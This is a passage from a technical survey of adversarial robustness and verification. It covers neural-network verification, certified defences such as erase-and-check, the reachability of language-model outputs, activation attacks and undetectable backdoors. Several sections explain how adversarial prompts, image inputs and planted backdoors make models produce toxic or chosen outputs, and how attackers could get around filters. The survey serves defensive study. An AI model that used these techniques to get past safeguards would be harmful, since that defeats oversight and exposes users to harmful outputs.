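Another way to explore a confident region is to see how far it extends from a photograph of its class. Balasubramanian, Sriramanan and colleagues (2023), in *Exploring Geometry of Blind Spots in Vision Models*, start with a photograph of one thing, such as a goose, and move it step by step towards a photograph of another, such as a terrier. At each step they remove the part of the movement that would change the network's confidence in "goose", and add a small correction that raises that confidence.

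With a standard ResNet-50, the final images differed from the target photographs by a root mean square of about two grey levels per value, but the network still confidently assigned them to the original class. With an adversarially trained ResNet-50, the difference was about seven grey levels. The average confidence along the straight lines from the starting photographs to these final images was 0.96 for the standard network and 0.93 for the adversarially trained one.

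The researchers describe the region as star-like, with a photograph at its centre and arms that reach towards images of every other class they tried. Like the cross of perpendicular lines, such a region can come close to a huge number of images while filling very little of the space.

They estimated the width of the arms by testing 66 evenly spaced points in triangles formed by a starting photograph and two of the final images. In the standard ResNet-50, confidence stayed within 0.1 of its value at the starting photograph in 51% of the triangle on average, compared with 79% in the adversarially trained one. For a vision transformer, adversarial training instead reduced this share from 67% to 43%. The confident region around a photograph can therefore be wider in a more robust network, even though perceptual manifolds have lower participation ratios in such networks. These results are compatible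 because the participation ratios describe images reached from noise, while the triangle test covers blends of near-photographs and uses a threshold that depends on the starting photograph.

### Whether a lower dimension would make networks robust

Salvatore and colleagues argue that networks cannot become robust until their perceptual manifolds are about as low-dimensional as sets of natural images. Their evidence is a correlation across existing networks, none of which had been trained to reduce this dimension. An experiment that lowered the dimension directly and then measured robustness would be a much stronger test.

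Part of the correlation may come from using a fixed threshold of 0.9. Robust networks typically give the correct class of a CIFAR-10 image a probability of only 60% to 70%, while standard networks often give it 95% or more. The threshold is therefore stricter for robust networks, and a stricter threshold makes the region smaller and further away.

Longer distances could also cause the lower measured dimension. Adversarial training makes it harder for small changes to alter a network's output, so a search that starts from noise has to travel further to reach high confidence. As the samples move further, they can lose the even spread of the noise, which lowers their participation ratio. The measured dimension and distance come from the same searches, so their correlation is not independent evidence that high dimension causes short distances.

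In principle, a classifier can be robust on photographs even if it has a perceptual manifold that fills almost the whole cube, so robustness does not strictly require a low dimension. Suppose a classifier confidently labels everything within a small distance of any dog photograph "dog", and everything else "cat". If photographs of dogs and cats are far enough apart, small changes to them never fool it, even though it confidently labels almost all noise "cat". Real networks do not seem to work this way, since their distances from noise and from photographs rise and fall together.

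Fort and colleagues found that networks with higher-dimensional regions usually performed better. The dimension was higher in networks that were wider, had more training data, or coped better with random noise and common image corruptions. It was lower in networks trained on randomly shuffled labels, which learn nothing useful about new images. Averaging the predictions of several networks was the exception, since it improved accuracy but lowered the dimension. For small groups, the codimension grew roughly in proportion to the number of networks, as it would if each network's region had an independent orientation.

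These results do not contradict the trend across the 18 networks, because Fort and colleagues studied random corruptions instead of deliberate attacks and used a different definition of dimension. But the results mean that a low dimension is not, in general, a sign of a better network.

### Extending the argument to text

Salvatore and colleagues suggest, but did not test, that language models have a similar problem. They think it likely that, for any given token, exponentially many gibberish strings would make a model give that token a high probability of coming next.

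A related experiment shows that meaningless text can make up most of the inputs that a language classifier confidently assigns to a class. Liu, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluation of human-model prediction difference on the Internet Scale of Data*, sampled token strings according to the output they produced in a classifier that could tell positive film reviews from negative ones with 91% accuracy. The strings it rated as strongly positive tended to be collections of favourable words without sentence structure. They also sampled strings to which GPT-2, an early language model, assigned a fairly high probability. At 25 tokens, most were easy to understand, but at 100 tokens, most were repetitive and hard to follow.

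Even if the conjecture is true for single tokens, it may not be true for harmful replies. A harmful reply usually consists of many tokens, and a prompt that makes the first token likely doesn't necessarily make the rest likely.

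## Can the volume of an unsafe region be computed?

Formal verification tools can prove that a network has no unsafe inputs in a stated region. The user gives a range for each input and a condition that the output must meet. A complete verifier either proves that the condition holds throughout the region or returns an input that violates it. A single violation gives little information about the volume of unsafe inputs, because the verifier returns a violating input whether the network fails on a tiny part of the region or on half of it.

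*The #DNN-Verification Problem* (Marzari, Corsi and colleagues, 2023) therefore turns verification into counting. It defines the violation rate as the fraction of inputs in the region that violate the condition. Computers store numbers with limited precision, so the region contains a finite number of inputs. For continuous inputs, the rate is the fraction of the region's volume in which the condition is violated.

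### Splitting a region until each part is wholly safe or unsafe

Suppose a network has two inputs between 0 and 1 and computes

y = 1.5 − ReLU(x₁ + x₂),

and that y must never be negative. The unsafe inputs are those with x₁ + x₂ above 1.5. They form a triangle that fills 12.5% of the square of possible inputs. A counting algorithm can find this figure without knowing the shape in advance.

The whole square contains both safe and unsafe inputs, so the algorithm cuts it into four smaller squares. In three of them x₁ + x₂ never exceeds 1.5, so they are safe. The fourth, in the upper right corner, is mixed. Cutting it into four again gives one safe square, one unsafe square and two mixed ones, ignoring points exactly on the boundary. The unsafe square fills 6.25% of the original and the mixed ones fill 12.5%, so the violation rate is between 6.25% and 18.75%. Each further round halves the mixed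 area. After ten rounds it is below 0.05%, spread over 512 squares.

The exact algorithm of Marzari and colleagues works the same way, except that it halves one input range at a time. It calls a verifier twice for each part, first to look for an unsafe input and then to look for a safe one. The part is wholly safe if the verifier proves it contains no unsafe inputs, and wholly unsafe if the verifier proves it contains no safe ones. In the paper's two-input example, 8,951 of 10,201 grid points are unsafe, a violation rate of 87.7%.

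One way to prove that a part is safe is interval propagation. *Analyzing Adversarial Inputs in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Corsi, Amir and colleagues, 2024) uses it to study networks that control agents. The method computes a lower and an upper bound on the value of every unit, layer by layer. If the output range is −5 to 9, the output can never exceed 10. We can't tell from this range whether the output can exceed 5, because the computed range is often wider than the true one. Smaller parts give tighter ranges, which is another reason to split.

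The computation required rises steeply with the number of inputs, because the mixed parts lie along a boundary that has only one dimension fewer than the input space. If the parts are 1/1,024 wide, a flat boundary across the region passes through roughly a thousand of them with two inputs, 10¹² with five and 10²⁷ with ten.

### Why counting is hard

No known method avoids this growth in every case, because even finding one violation is NP-complete. Marzari and colleagues prove that counting violations is #P-complete, the counting equivalent of NP-complete. Their proof translates a logical formula with true-or-false variables into a ReLU network, so that each way of making the formula true corresponds to exactly one violation. An efficient algorithm for counting violations could therefore also be used to count the solutions of any such formula efficiently.

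Even a rough count is hard in the worst case. An algorithm that guarantees an answer within a factor of two must distinguish no violations from one, which is the original verification problem. *Enumerating Safe Regions in Deep Neural Networks with Provable Probabilistic Guarantees* (Marzari, Corsi and colleagues, 2023) notes that no deterministic polynomial-time algorithm can guarantee a count within any constant factor of the true one unless P equals NP. This result concerns relative error. Random sampling can easily estimate a violation rate to within one percentage point, but that estimate cannot distinguish a rate of zero from a rate of one in a billion.

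### An approximate count with a guarantee

The paper that introduced the counting problem also describes a randomised algorithm, CountingProVe, which counts violations in a small part of the region and scales up the result:

1. Sample some violations and cut the region along one input at their median, so that each side contains about half of them.
2. Toss a coin to choose one side, and discard the other.
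3. Repeat until the remaining part is small enough for an exact count.
4. After s cuts, multiply the count by 2ˢ, then divide it by a safety factor of 2^β.

Each violation has a 1/2ˢ probability of being in the final part, so the scaled count, before the safety factor, is right on average even if the cuts are uneven. A single run's estimate can still be far too high. By Markov's inequality, which limits how often a non-negative quantity can exceed a multiple of its average, one run overestimates the true rate with a probability of at most 2^(−β). The algorithm performs t runs and keeps the lowest estimate. This is too high only if every run's estimate was, so the probability of an error falls to at most 2^(−βt). With the paper's values of β = 0.02 and t = 350, the result is a valid lower bound with a probability of at least 99.2%. Applying the same procedure to the safe inputs gives an upper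 bound on the violation rate.

The table shows four of the networks tested. The last is one of the 45 networks in ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for aircraft. The safety condition for this network is that when another aircraft is distant and much slower, "clear of conflict" should never have the highest of the five scores.

| Network | Inputs | Hidden layers | Exact violation rate | Approximate range | Time for the range |
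|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random test network | 2 | 2 of 32 units | 55.22%, in 196 minutes | 54.13% to 57.5% | 34 minutes |
| Random test network | 5 | 2 of 32 units | unfinished after 24 hours | 48.59% to 52.22% | 124 minutes |
| Random test network | 10 | 2 of 32 units | unfinished after 24 hours | 74.25% to 77.23% | 300 minutes |
| ACAS Xu 2.7 | 5 | 6 of 50 units | unfinished after 24 hours | 2.35% to 5.22% | 240 minutes |

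Across 34 ACAS Xu networks, CountingProVe's ranges for the violation rate averaged 2.8 percentage points wide, which is too wide to measure a small unsafe set, and each took about four hours to compute. For network 3.3, a standard verifier proved in 74 seconds that there were no violations, while CountingProVe could only place the rate between 0% and 2.54%. The lower bound is also useless when violations are rare, because a single run that ends in a part of the input space without violations reduces it to zero.

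### Enclosing the region in simple shapes

To retrain a network or block its unsafe inputs, engineers need to know where those inputs are, which a violation rate does not show. Corsi and colleagues found that the unsafe inputs of trained agents can be concentrated in small regions that ordinary testing is likely to miss, and that even a few such inputs can greatly affect safety.

The preimage of a set of outputs is the set of inputs that lead to them. Preimage approximation describes it with simple shapes, such as boxes or other regions with flat sides. An under-approximation lies inside the preimage, and an over-approximation contains all of it. *Efficient Preimage Approximation for Neural Network Certification* (Björklund, Zaitsev and colleagues, 2025) describes PREMAP2, which computes both.

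PREMAP2 uses straight lines to bound each ReLU that could be either on or off. For example, if a unit's weighted sum z can be anything from −1 to 1, its output is never above (z + 1)/2 and never below zero. Combining these bounds through all the layers gives two linear functions of the input, one never above the network's output and one never below it. The inputs where the lower function is positive form a flat-sided shape inside the preimage, because the network's output must be positive there too. To enlarge the shape, the algorithm picks one ReLU and handles the inputs that turn it on separately from those that turn it off. In each case the unit is exactly linear, so it no longer adds approximation error. For images, this works better than splitting the range of each pixel, because there are so many pixels.

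The largest tests used classifiers for images of 32 × 32 pixels. An attacker could replace one patch, from 3 × 3 to 6 × 6 pixels, with any colours, so 27 to 108 of the 3,072 input values could vary. For traffic signs, the goal was to find, within ten minutes per case, shapes that covered 90% of the patches that leave the label unchanged. PREMAP2 met this goal in 85% of cases for a network with three fully connected layers of 300 units and in 70% for a small convolutional network, compared with 50% and 36% for its predecessor.

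The method proves that every input inside the shapes keeps its label, but it estimates the volume of the shapes by random sampling. Covering 90% of the safe patches does not give a useful upper limit on the volume of a small unsafe set. Björklund and colleagues note that nearly all patches tend to leave the label unchanged, so the 10% of safe patches left uncovered can take up far more volume than the patches that change the label.

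Accepting a small error makes the search faster. In *On the Probabilistic Learnability of Compact Neural Network Preimage Bounds*, Marzari, Bicego and colleagues (2025) fit decision trees to sampled inputs and take candidate boxes from the trees. They then draw about 1,400 fresh inputs from each box and keep it only if all of them have the required output. This gives 99.9% confidence that at least 99.5% of a kept box has that output. On one set of collision-avoidance networks, an exact method needed 131 shapes and 6,352 seconds on average. The original PREMAP covered about 91% of the preimage with 15 shapes in 12.8 seconds, and the new method, RF-ProVe, achieved nearly the same coverage with 15 boxes in 0.3 seconds. However, the guarantee allows up to 0.5% of a kept box to have the wrong output, so an unsafe set that fills a thousandth of the region could lie entirely inside boxes labelled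 safe.

In *Probabilistic Verification of Neural Networks via Efficient Probabilistic Hull Generation*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2026) compute bounds that hold whichever samples are drawn. They assume Gaussian inputs and split the input space into boxes, as in the two-input example. If the boxes proved safe have a total probability of L and the boxes proved unsafe a total of M, the probability of an unsafe input must lie between M and 1 − L. The probability of each box is a product of one-dimensional Gaussian probabilities, so it can be computed without sampling. The algorithm does use samples to find the safety boundary and place its cuts close to it, which made it up to ten times faster than basic splitting. The tests covered ACAS Xu and a rocket lander controller. Because the Gaussian is unbounded and the starting box is finite, some probability lies outside the box and remains undecided.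 For example, a starting box with 99.999% of the probability cannot give an upper bound below one in 100,000 on the probability of an unsafe input.

Two other recent papers extend these methods. *Propagation of Interval Belief Structures and Imprecise Copulas for Neural Network Verification* (2026) computes guaranteed bounds when the distribution of the inputs and the dependence between them are only partly known. The paper describes quantitative verification as "comparatively underdeveloped". *Enumeration-Guided Training of Neural Hamilton-Jacobi Safety Certificates* (2026) trains networks that serve as proofs that a controlled system stays safe. It finds the inputs where such a proof fails, uses them to guide further training, and leaves the final check to an ordinary verifier.

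Language models have far larger inputs. Llama 3 8B represents each token as 4,096 numbers, so a 20-token prompt becomes 81,920 numbers, whereas the patch experiments varied at most 108. PREMAP2 also requires the target outputs to be defined by a list of linear inequalities, and nobody has such a list for harmful text.

### How much random sampling can establish

If only the volume matters, simple random sampling can be much faster and more precise than counting. For ACAS Xu network 2.1, CountingProVe took about four hours to place the violation rate between 0.45% and 5.01%. For the same network and safety condition, *Enumerating Safe Regions* reports an estimate of 0.75% from a million random inputs, which took 0.6 seconds. The 99% margin of error for a sample of that size is about 0.02 percentage points. CountingProVe's guarantee is also probabilistic, so both methods have a small chance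 of being wrong.

The precision of sampling does not depend on the number of inputs or the size of the network, except that larger networks take longer to run. Its weakness is rare failures. If a share p of inputs is unsafe, the probability that N independent draws are all safe is (1 − p)ᴺ. Setting this to 5% and solving for p gives

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/N) ≈ 3/N.

If a tester sees no failures in N draws from a distribution, the unsafe share under that distribution is at most about 3/N at 95% confidence. A million safe draws give an upper limit of three in a million. A limit of 10⁻⁹ takes about 3 billion draws, or 35 days at a thousand draws per second. The same formula gives OpenAI's figure from the first section, that a failure must occur in about 0.003% of conversations to be likely to appear among 100,000 of them.

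### Reaching rare failures in stages

Multilevel splitting can estimate much smaller probabilities by breaking a rare event into a series of more common ones. Webb, Rainforth and colleagues applied it to neural networks in *A Statistical Approach to Assessing Neural Network Robustness* (2018). The method needs a score that shows how close an input is to failure. For a classifier, this can be the highest score of any wrong class minus the score of the correct class, so that an input is misclassified when the difference is positive. With a series of rising thresholds, the last of which is failure itself, the probability becomes

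P(failure) = P(reach level 1) × P(reach level 2, given level 1) × … × P(failure, given the last level before it).

For example, with Gaussian noise and a flat boundary 6 standard deviations from the image, about one noisy copy in a billion crosses the boundary. One copy in ten moves at least 1.28 standard deviations towards it, one in ten of those reaches 2.33, one in ten of those reaches 3.09, and so on. Nine such stages reach the boundary, so the probability of crossing it is about (1/10)⁹, or 10⁻⁹.

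The algorithm starts with random inputs and keeps the highest-scoring 10%. It copies these to restore the original number and moves each copy by a series of random steps, rejecting any step that would bring the score below the current threshold. It then sets the next threshold and repeats. With 1,000 inputs at each of nine levels, the standard error would ideally be about 28% of the estimate. If each input took 100 steps per level, the whole run would take around a million network evaluations. Simple sampling would need billions of draws to find a few failures.

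The method's efficiency depends on a score that rises gradually as inputs approach a failure. If the unsafe inputs form an isolated pocket and the score does not rise near it, the samples will probably move elsewhere and the estimate will be too low. Unlike the 3/N rule, the method also gives no general upper limit at a stated confidence level. A later section describes related ways to estimate the probability of rare outputs from language models.

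### Guarantees that do not require a volume

Some defences guarantee safety near a given input without measuring the unsafe set. For images, the best-known is randomized smoothing, for which Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter proved a tight guarantee in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (2019). The smoothed classifier adds Gaussian noise to many copies of an image, runs an ordinary network on all of them, and returns the most common label. If a share p of all possible noisy copies receives that label, and p is above one half, then no change to the image shorter than

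R = s Φ⁻¹(p)

can alter the smoothed label. As before, s is the standard deviation of the noise and Φ is the normal distribution function. For p = 99%, R is 2.33s.

The section on concentration of measure used the same relation to get an upper limit on the distance from a typical noisy copy to an error. Here it gives a lower limit on how far the image must move before its smoothed label changes. The original network can still misclassify inputs much closer to the image, but those inputs fill too little of the surrounding space to change the smoothed label.

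Estimating p takes a lot of computation. Cohen and his co-authors used 100,000 noisy copies per image. Even if every copy receives the same label, we can conclude with 99.9% confidence only that p is at least 99.993%, which limits R to about 3.8s. Doubling this radius without increasing the noise would take more than 500 trillion copies. Adding more noise also increases the radius, but it makes the images harder to classify. For 49% of ImageNet test images, the smoothed classifier was correct and provably stable against all changes shorter than 0.5. The guarantee covers only stability, so a wrong label can also be certified.

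Prompts need a different approach, because an attacker can add text that is longer than the original request. Kumar, Agarwal and colleagues (2023), in *Certifying LLM Safety against Adversarial Prompting*, propose erase-and-check, which uses a filter to label prompts as harmful or safe. Suppose an attacker adds up to 20 tokens to the end of a harmful request. The defence runs the filter on the full prompt, then on the prompt without its last token, without its last two tokens, and so on up to 20. One of these versions is the original request, so if the filter labels that request harmful, the defence rejects the prompt whatever the attacker added. With the vocabulary from the first section, these 21 checks cover all 10¹⁰⁰ possible 20-token endings.

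The number of checks grows when the attacker has more freedom. A 50-token prompt needs almost a thousand checks if the attacker can insert one block of up to 20 tokens anywhere. If the attacker can scatter six tokens through the prompt, it needs about 18 million, one for each way to erase six or fewer tokens. For 20 scattered tokens, it needs about 10¹⁴. In the experiments, a small filter took 0.3 seconds per prompt for inserted blocks of up to 30 tokens and 28 seconds for six scattered tokens.

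The guarantee covers only the harmful requests that the filter detects. A filter based on the language model Llama 2 detected 92% of the harmful requests in a test set. A smaller model trained for the task, DistilBERT, detected all 120 of its test requests, which by the 3/N rule is consistent with a miss rate of up to 2.5% on similar requests. An attacker can also look for requests that the filter misses, or rewrite a request so completely that erasing parts of it never produces a version the filter detects. Kumar and colleagues leave attacks that change the original request to future work.

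Each extra check is also another chance to reject a harmless prompt. For example, erasing the last word of "How do I build a bomb shelter?" leaves a question about building a bomb. When the defence erased up to 20 tokens from the end, it accepted 97% of harmless prompts with the Llama 2 filter and 98% with DistilBERT. The Llama 2 filter's accuracy fell faster when the defence erased blocks from anywhere in the prompt.

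### Unsafe inputs that no efficient test can find

Better algorithms cannot remove every obstacle. Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues proved in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (2022) that, under a standard cryptographic assumption, someone who trains a classifier can hide unsafe inputs in it by planting a backdoor. Anyone with a secret key can then alter any input slightly to get the label they want, but a tester who lacks the key and can only run the network cannot efficiently find even one input on which it differs from the honestly trained version. Under stronger assumptions, and for certain simple training methods, the backdoor stays hidden even from a tester who can inspect all the weights and the training data.

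The backdoor's unsafe inputs must then have negligible probability under every distribution that a tester can sample efficiently, or sampling would reveal them. Yet every input is close to one of them. Only someone with the key can find one efficiently. Multilevel splitting would fail too, because it is an efficient test.

The theorem concerns networks that someone has deliberately altered. It does not rule out exact verification, which can take exponential time, or defences that work without detecting the backdoor. For example, the guarantee of randomized smoothing holds for any underlying network, so changes within the certified radius cannot alter the smoothed label, even if the network contains a backdoor.

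## Which outputs can a prompt make a language model produce?

The reachable set of a language model contains every output that some allowed prompt can make it produce. If a harmful text lies outside this set, no user can get the model to produce it.

Taken literally, the definition puts almost every output in the reachable set. A language model chooses each token at random, using a formula that gives every token in the vocabulary a probability above zero. A reply of 20 tokens that each have a probability of one in a million has a probability of 10⁻¹²⁰, so it is in the reachable set even though the model will practically never produce it. Some sampling settings discard very unlikely tokens, but then the reachable set depends on the setting as well as the model.

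The set is informative only with a limit on the output's probability, the prompt's length or the computation needed to find the prompt. For example, it could include only outputs that some prompt of at most ten tokens produces at least half the time. A probability threshold for single strings can still miss harm, because a model can word the same dangerous instructions in many ways, each improbable. The harmful continuation mass, which the next section covers, is the total probability of all these versions.

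### A limit from counting

Under greedy decoding, the model always picks the most probable next token, so each prompt leads to exactly one output. With a vocabulary of V tokens, there are Vᵏ prompts of k tokens, so these prompts can reach at most Vᵏ outputs.

With 100,000 tokens in the vocabulary, there are 10⁵⁰ prompts of ten tokens and 10¹⁰⁰ replies of 20 tokens. If each prompt produces only one reply, these prompts can reach at most one reply in 10⁵⁰. Under random sampling, a single prompt can give a probability of at least 1% to no more than 100 replies, so the ten-token prompts can reach at most 10⁵² replies at that threshold.

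This bound gives little protection against harmful replies because it limits how many replies are reachable but not which ones. If one 20-token string in 10⁶⁰ were harmful, there would be 10⁴⁰ harmful strings, few enough that the 10⁵⁰ prompts could in principle reach all of them. The bound also excludes no replies once prompts are as long as the replies. For example, a prompt that asks a model to repeat a text has to include that text, so it is always longer than the output.

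### Steering a single token

Bhargava, Looi and colleagues (2023), in *What's the Magic Word?*, were among the first to measure reachable sets in real models. Their definitions come from control theory, the branch of engineering that studies how inputs steer a system. The model starts with a fixed piece of text, and the user adds a prompt of at most k tokens. An output is reachable from that text if at least one of these prompts makes the model generate it immediately under greedy decoding. A model is k-ε controllable on a collection of texts and target outputs if at most a fraction ε of the targets are unreachable.

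The experiments covered three models, Falcon-7b, Falcon-40b and Llama-7b, with passages from Wikipedia as the fixed text. The target was always a single token, and the researchers used automated search to look for a prompt of up to ten tokens that produced it. They tried three kinds of target:

- The token that really came next in the passage was reachable at least 97% of the time, in a test with 5,000 passages of 8 to 32 tokens.
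- The 75 tokens that the model considered most likely were reachable at least 85% of the time, in a test with 25 passages.
- Tokens drawn evenly from the whole range, from most to least likely, were reachable 46% of the time for Falcon-7b.

The first figure is the least surprising, since the model often already gives the true next token a high probability. In the third test, among the tokens that the search reached, the prompt length needed hardly depended on how likely the token had been at the start. In some cases, a prompt of four tokens or fewer turned one of the least likely tokens into the most likely. A low probability under ordinary conditions is therefore weak evidence that no prompt can produce an output.

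The search missed more than half of the targets in the third test, but not because there were too few possible prompts. With the vocabulary of 65,536 tokens that the paper gives for Falcon, there are about 10⁴⁸ ten-token prompts and only 65,536 possible targets.

Proving that no prompt can produce an output requires analysing the model's structure. Bhargava and colleagues derived such a proof for a single self-attention head, a component that combines information from different tokens. The head takes a vector for each token and outputs, at each position, a weighted average of vectors computed from all the tokens. To produce a desired output exactly, the prompt has to cancel the part of the fixed text's contribution that points in a different direction from that output. Each prompt token can cancel at most γ, which depends on the head's weights, the fixed text and the maximum length of the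 token vectors. If the part to be cancelled is longer than kγ, no prompt of k tokens can produce the desired output. For example, if that part has length 5 and γ is 0.4, the prompt needs at least 13 tokens, and even that may not be enough.

A full language model has many such heads in each of many layers, and the theorem does not cover the other operations between them. The theorem also concerns exact vectors, but many different vectors lead to the same token. It therefore does not rule out any particular text for a real model.

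### What a failed search proves

When a search finds no prompt that produces a given output, either none exists or the search was too weak. Carlini, Nasr and colleagues (2023), in *Are aligned neural networks adversarially aligned?*, separated these explanations with tests that were certain to have a solution. They ran up to a million token strings through GPT-2 and selected outputs that appeared for only about one string in a million, so they already knew a string that produced each output. They then tested whether two of the leading automated search methods of the time could also find strings that produced these outputs.

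The better method solved 11% of the tests, and the other solved 3%. When the methods could use ten times as many tokens as the known solution, the rates rose to 31% and 10%. Most failures in these tests therefore happened because the methods missed a solution that existed.

Vicuna is a chat model whose training discouraged toxic replies. With 30 tokens to work with, the same two methods made it produce a chosen toxic phrase in at most 8% of cases. This low rate does not establish that Vicuna is robust, because the methods miss most known solutions. Carlini and colleagues also attacked four models that accept images as well as text, and altered images produced the toxic output in every case. One of these models, Mini GPT-4, passes its images to an unmodified Vicuna, so inputs that lead Vicuna to toxic replies do exist, at least as image data. The researchers conjectured that better search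 methods would find text prompts that do the same.

Search methods have improved since, and Bhargava and colleagues already used a stronger one. But their figures are still lower limits on what is reachable, because a better search might find many of the 54% of targets that theirs missed. Tests that use brute force to supply known solutions include only solutions common enough to turn up in the sample, so the tests cannot show how well a method finds much rarer ones.

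### From exact tokens to meanings and measured properties

For safety, the meaning of a text usually matters more than its exact tokens. In *Taming AI Bots*, Soatto et al. (2023) define a meaning as a class of sentences that a given classifier treats as equivalent, even if they share no words. They consider only meaningful sentences, which a person could have spoken and would understand. They argue that a well-trained model can reach any meaning, though perhaps with small probability. They also define a stronger property, almost certain reachability, and derive conditions under which a model has it for all meanings, given enough time and memory.

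Bhargava and colleagues object that this restriction excludes gibberish, so the result does not cover gibberish prompts. Attackers use such prompts. For outputs, however, grouping sentences by meaning suits a safety rule better than listing exact strings. The argument also depends on assumptions about well-trained models, and the paper's limited experiments test some of those assumptions rather than the conclusion. Soatto and colleagues add that a designer could build safeguards into the sampling process to keep a model away from undesirable states, so a controllable model is not necessarily unsafe.

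A simpler approach is to measure one property of the output, such as its length or its formality, and ask which values are reachable. Cheng, Amo Alonso and colleagues (2026), in *GenCtrl*, do this by random sampling. They choose a distribution of prompts, divide the possible values into N groups, and count a group as reachable if it occurs with a probability of at least p. By the reasoning behind the 3/N rule in the previous section, the probability that m independent samples miss any of these groups is at most N(1 − p)ᵐ. Setting this to δ gives the number of samples required:

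m = ln(δ/N) / ln(1 − p).

The theorem also requires at least N samples. With ten groups, a threshold of 5% and 95% confidence, 104 prompts are enough. The calculation requires no knowledge of the model, but rare outputs require many more prompts. With two groups, "safe" and "unsafe", and a threshold of one in a million, it takes about 3.7 million prompts.

Reachability is defined for a single opening of a conversation. A value is in the controllable set if it is reachable from nearly every opening, for example from at least 90% of them. To estimate this set, the researchers find the reachable values for many random openings and keep the values that are reachable from all of them. With 57 random openings, a value that is reachable from fewer than 90% of all possible openings has at most a 0.25% chance of being kept, assuming that the reachable set found for each opening is correct.

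In the main experiment, the researchers asked models for a story with a specified formality between 0 and 1, as scored by another network, and allowed an error of 0.1. After each story, the model received the requested score, the actual score and a message that the text was too formal or too informal. None of the three models, SmolLM3-3B, Qwen3-4B and Gemma3-4B, was fully controllable after five rounds. With five worked examples in the first request, Qwen3-4B and Gemma3-4B became fully controllable, but SmolLM3-3B did not. Models often overshot the target despite receiving both scores.

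Results varied widely between tasks. Gemma3-4B was almost perfectly accurate when asked for an odd or even number, or for a string of a given length. For Qwen models of 0.6 to 14 billion parameters, the controllable share of the formality range grew with size. The largest model still missed the requested formality by about 0.25 on average, compared with 0.33 for stories of random formality.

A model can also be steered without changing its prompt. In *Controllable AI*, Amo Alonso and Pavone (2026) propose a feedback controller that monitors a model while it generates text and corrects it without retraining. They argue that retraining alone cannot guarantee safe behaviour, because the requirements depend on the user, the task and the surroundings, which developers cannot fully list beforehand.

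### Why both results can be true

The formality results seem at first to conflict with Bhargava and colleagues' finding that a few tokens can make a very unlikely word come next. In the formality results, even five rounds of explicit feedback cannot reliably set the tone of a story.

The studies measure different things. Bhargava and colleagues need only one string that works, and it can be gibberish. Cheng and colleagues sample requests in ordinary language, ignore outcomes that are rare among the samples, and require the same outcome from almost every opening. They checked that some input does reach each requested formality, including the extremes of 0 and 1, but the models did not reliably produce it when plainly asked.

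The two measures can differ greatly. If a model produces a harmful reply only after one particular ten-token phrase, as in the first section's example, a sampling estimate would exclude that reply from the reachable set with high confidence, but an attacker who knows the phrase could obtain it every time. The estimate bounds how often the reply occurs when prompts are drawn from one distribution, and Cheng and colleagues warn that their guarantees do not transfer to another.

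A model may have low controllability only because it is bad at following instructions, including instructions to be careful, so low controllability is not evidence of safety.

### How much input it takes to dictate an output

Fort (2023), in *Scaling Laws for Adversarial Attacks on Language Model Activations*, measured how much more control it takes to dictate a whole reply than to change one token. A language model converts each input token into a vector of numbers, called activations, before processing it. Fort changed these numbers directly, by any amount, and looked for the longest sequence of random tokens that he could make the model produce, token for token, in half of his attempts.

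The number of output tokens an attacker could dictate grew in proportion to the number of input positions the attacker controlled. In a Pythia model with 1.4 billion parameters, controlling one position was enough to dictate about 120 to 130 output tokens.

To compare models, Fort converted both sides into bits. If each position has d activations stored with 16 bits each, controlling one position means controlling 16d bits. Choosing one token from a vocabulary of V takes log₂V bits, which is about 15.6 for these models. If one position dictates κ output tokens, the number of input bits per output bit is

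χ = 16d / (κ log₂V).

For the 1.4-billion-parameter model, d is 2,048 and κ is 128, so χ is about 16.

| Model | Parameters | Activations per position | Output tokens dictated per position | Input bits per output bit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TinyStories | 33 million | 768 | 27 | 29 |
| Pythia | 70 million | 512 | 24 | 22 |
| Pythia | 160 million | 768 | 36 | 22 |
| Pythia | 410 million | 1,024 | 70 | 15 |
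| Phi-1 | 1.3 billion | 2,048 | 43 | 49 |
| Phi-1.5 | 1.3 billion | 2,048 | 78 | 27 |
| Pythia | 1.4 billion | 2,048 | 128 | 16 |
| Pythia | 2.8 billion | 2,560 | 105 | 25 |

Fort summarises the result as 16 to 25 input bits per output bit across two orders of magnitude in model size. The figures in the table support this only for the Pythia family, where model size varies by a factor of 40 and the ratio ranges from 15 to 25 with no clear trend. The other three models needed 27 to 49 input bits per output bit, so the ratio also depends on how a model was built and trained. The larger Pythia models were easier to control per position, mainly because they have more activations at each one.

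The table also counts all 16 bits of each activation, but a model may not use this full precision. If only half of the bits affected the output, every ratio would be half as large.

Most users can change only tokens, which contain far less information than activations. Fort needed about 12 input tokens to make the smallest Pythia model produce one randomly chosen token in half of his attempts, 17 for two tokens and 33 for four. He estimates an average of about eight input tokens per output token. The 12-token figure agrees well with the results for Falcon-7b, where ten tokens were enough for 46% of targets, although the models and search methods differed.

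By the counting bound, an attacker needs prompts of at least t tokens to be able to make the model produce every possible sequence of t tokens, which is one input bit per output bit. The true requirement for this model therefore lies between one and about eight input bits per output bit. A better search could lower the upper figure but not the lower one.

An image can contain far more information than a text prompt. An image with 150,528 values of 8 bits each contains about 1.2 million bits, while a prompt of 100 tokens from a vocabulary of 100,000 contains about 1,700. This is consistent with the finding by Carlini and colleagues that searches over images succeeded where searches over text mostly failed, though images are also easier to search because pixel values can be adjusted gradually.

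Fort sees the results as support for the idea that adversarial examples arise because inputs have many more dimensions than outputs. The results fit that idea, but he did not limit the size of the changes. They therefore show how much an input can control, but not how close an ordinary input is to a harmful one.

They also do not imply that harmful replies require long prompts. At eight prompt tokens per reply token, forcing a particular 100-token reply would take a prompt of about 800 tokens. But an attacker rarely needs one exact wording. If one in a million two-token prompts led to some harmful reply, about 10,000 of the 10¹⁰ possible two-token prompts would work.

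### Whether a long enough prompt can elicit any behaviour

In *Fundamental Limitations of Alignment in Large Language Models*, Wolf, Avnery and colleagues (2023) argue that safety training that only makes a behaviour rare cannot make a model safe. Within their framework, they prove that for any behaviour the model has a non-zero probability of showing, there is a prompt that can bring it out. In their conference slides for the paper, they state more broadly that a sufficiently long prompt can always misalign a model whose weights are fixed.

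A language model can be described as a mixture of two imaginary writers, a badly behaved one with a small weight α and a well-behaved one with the remaining weight. Before any prompt, the model writes like the bad writer with probability α. A prompt changes the weights as evidence changes the odds between two hypotheses. If the bad writer would be much more likely than the good one to produce the prompt, the model's continuation shifts towards the bad writer.

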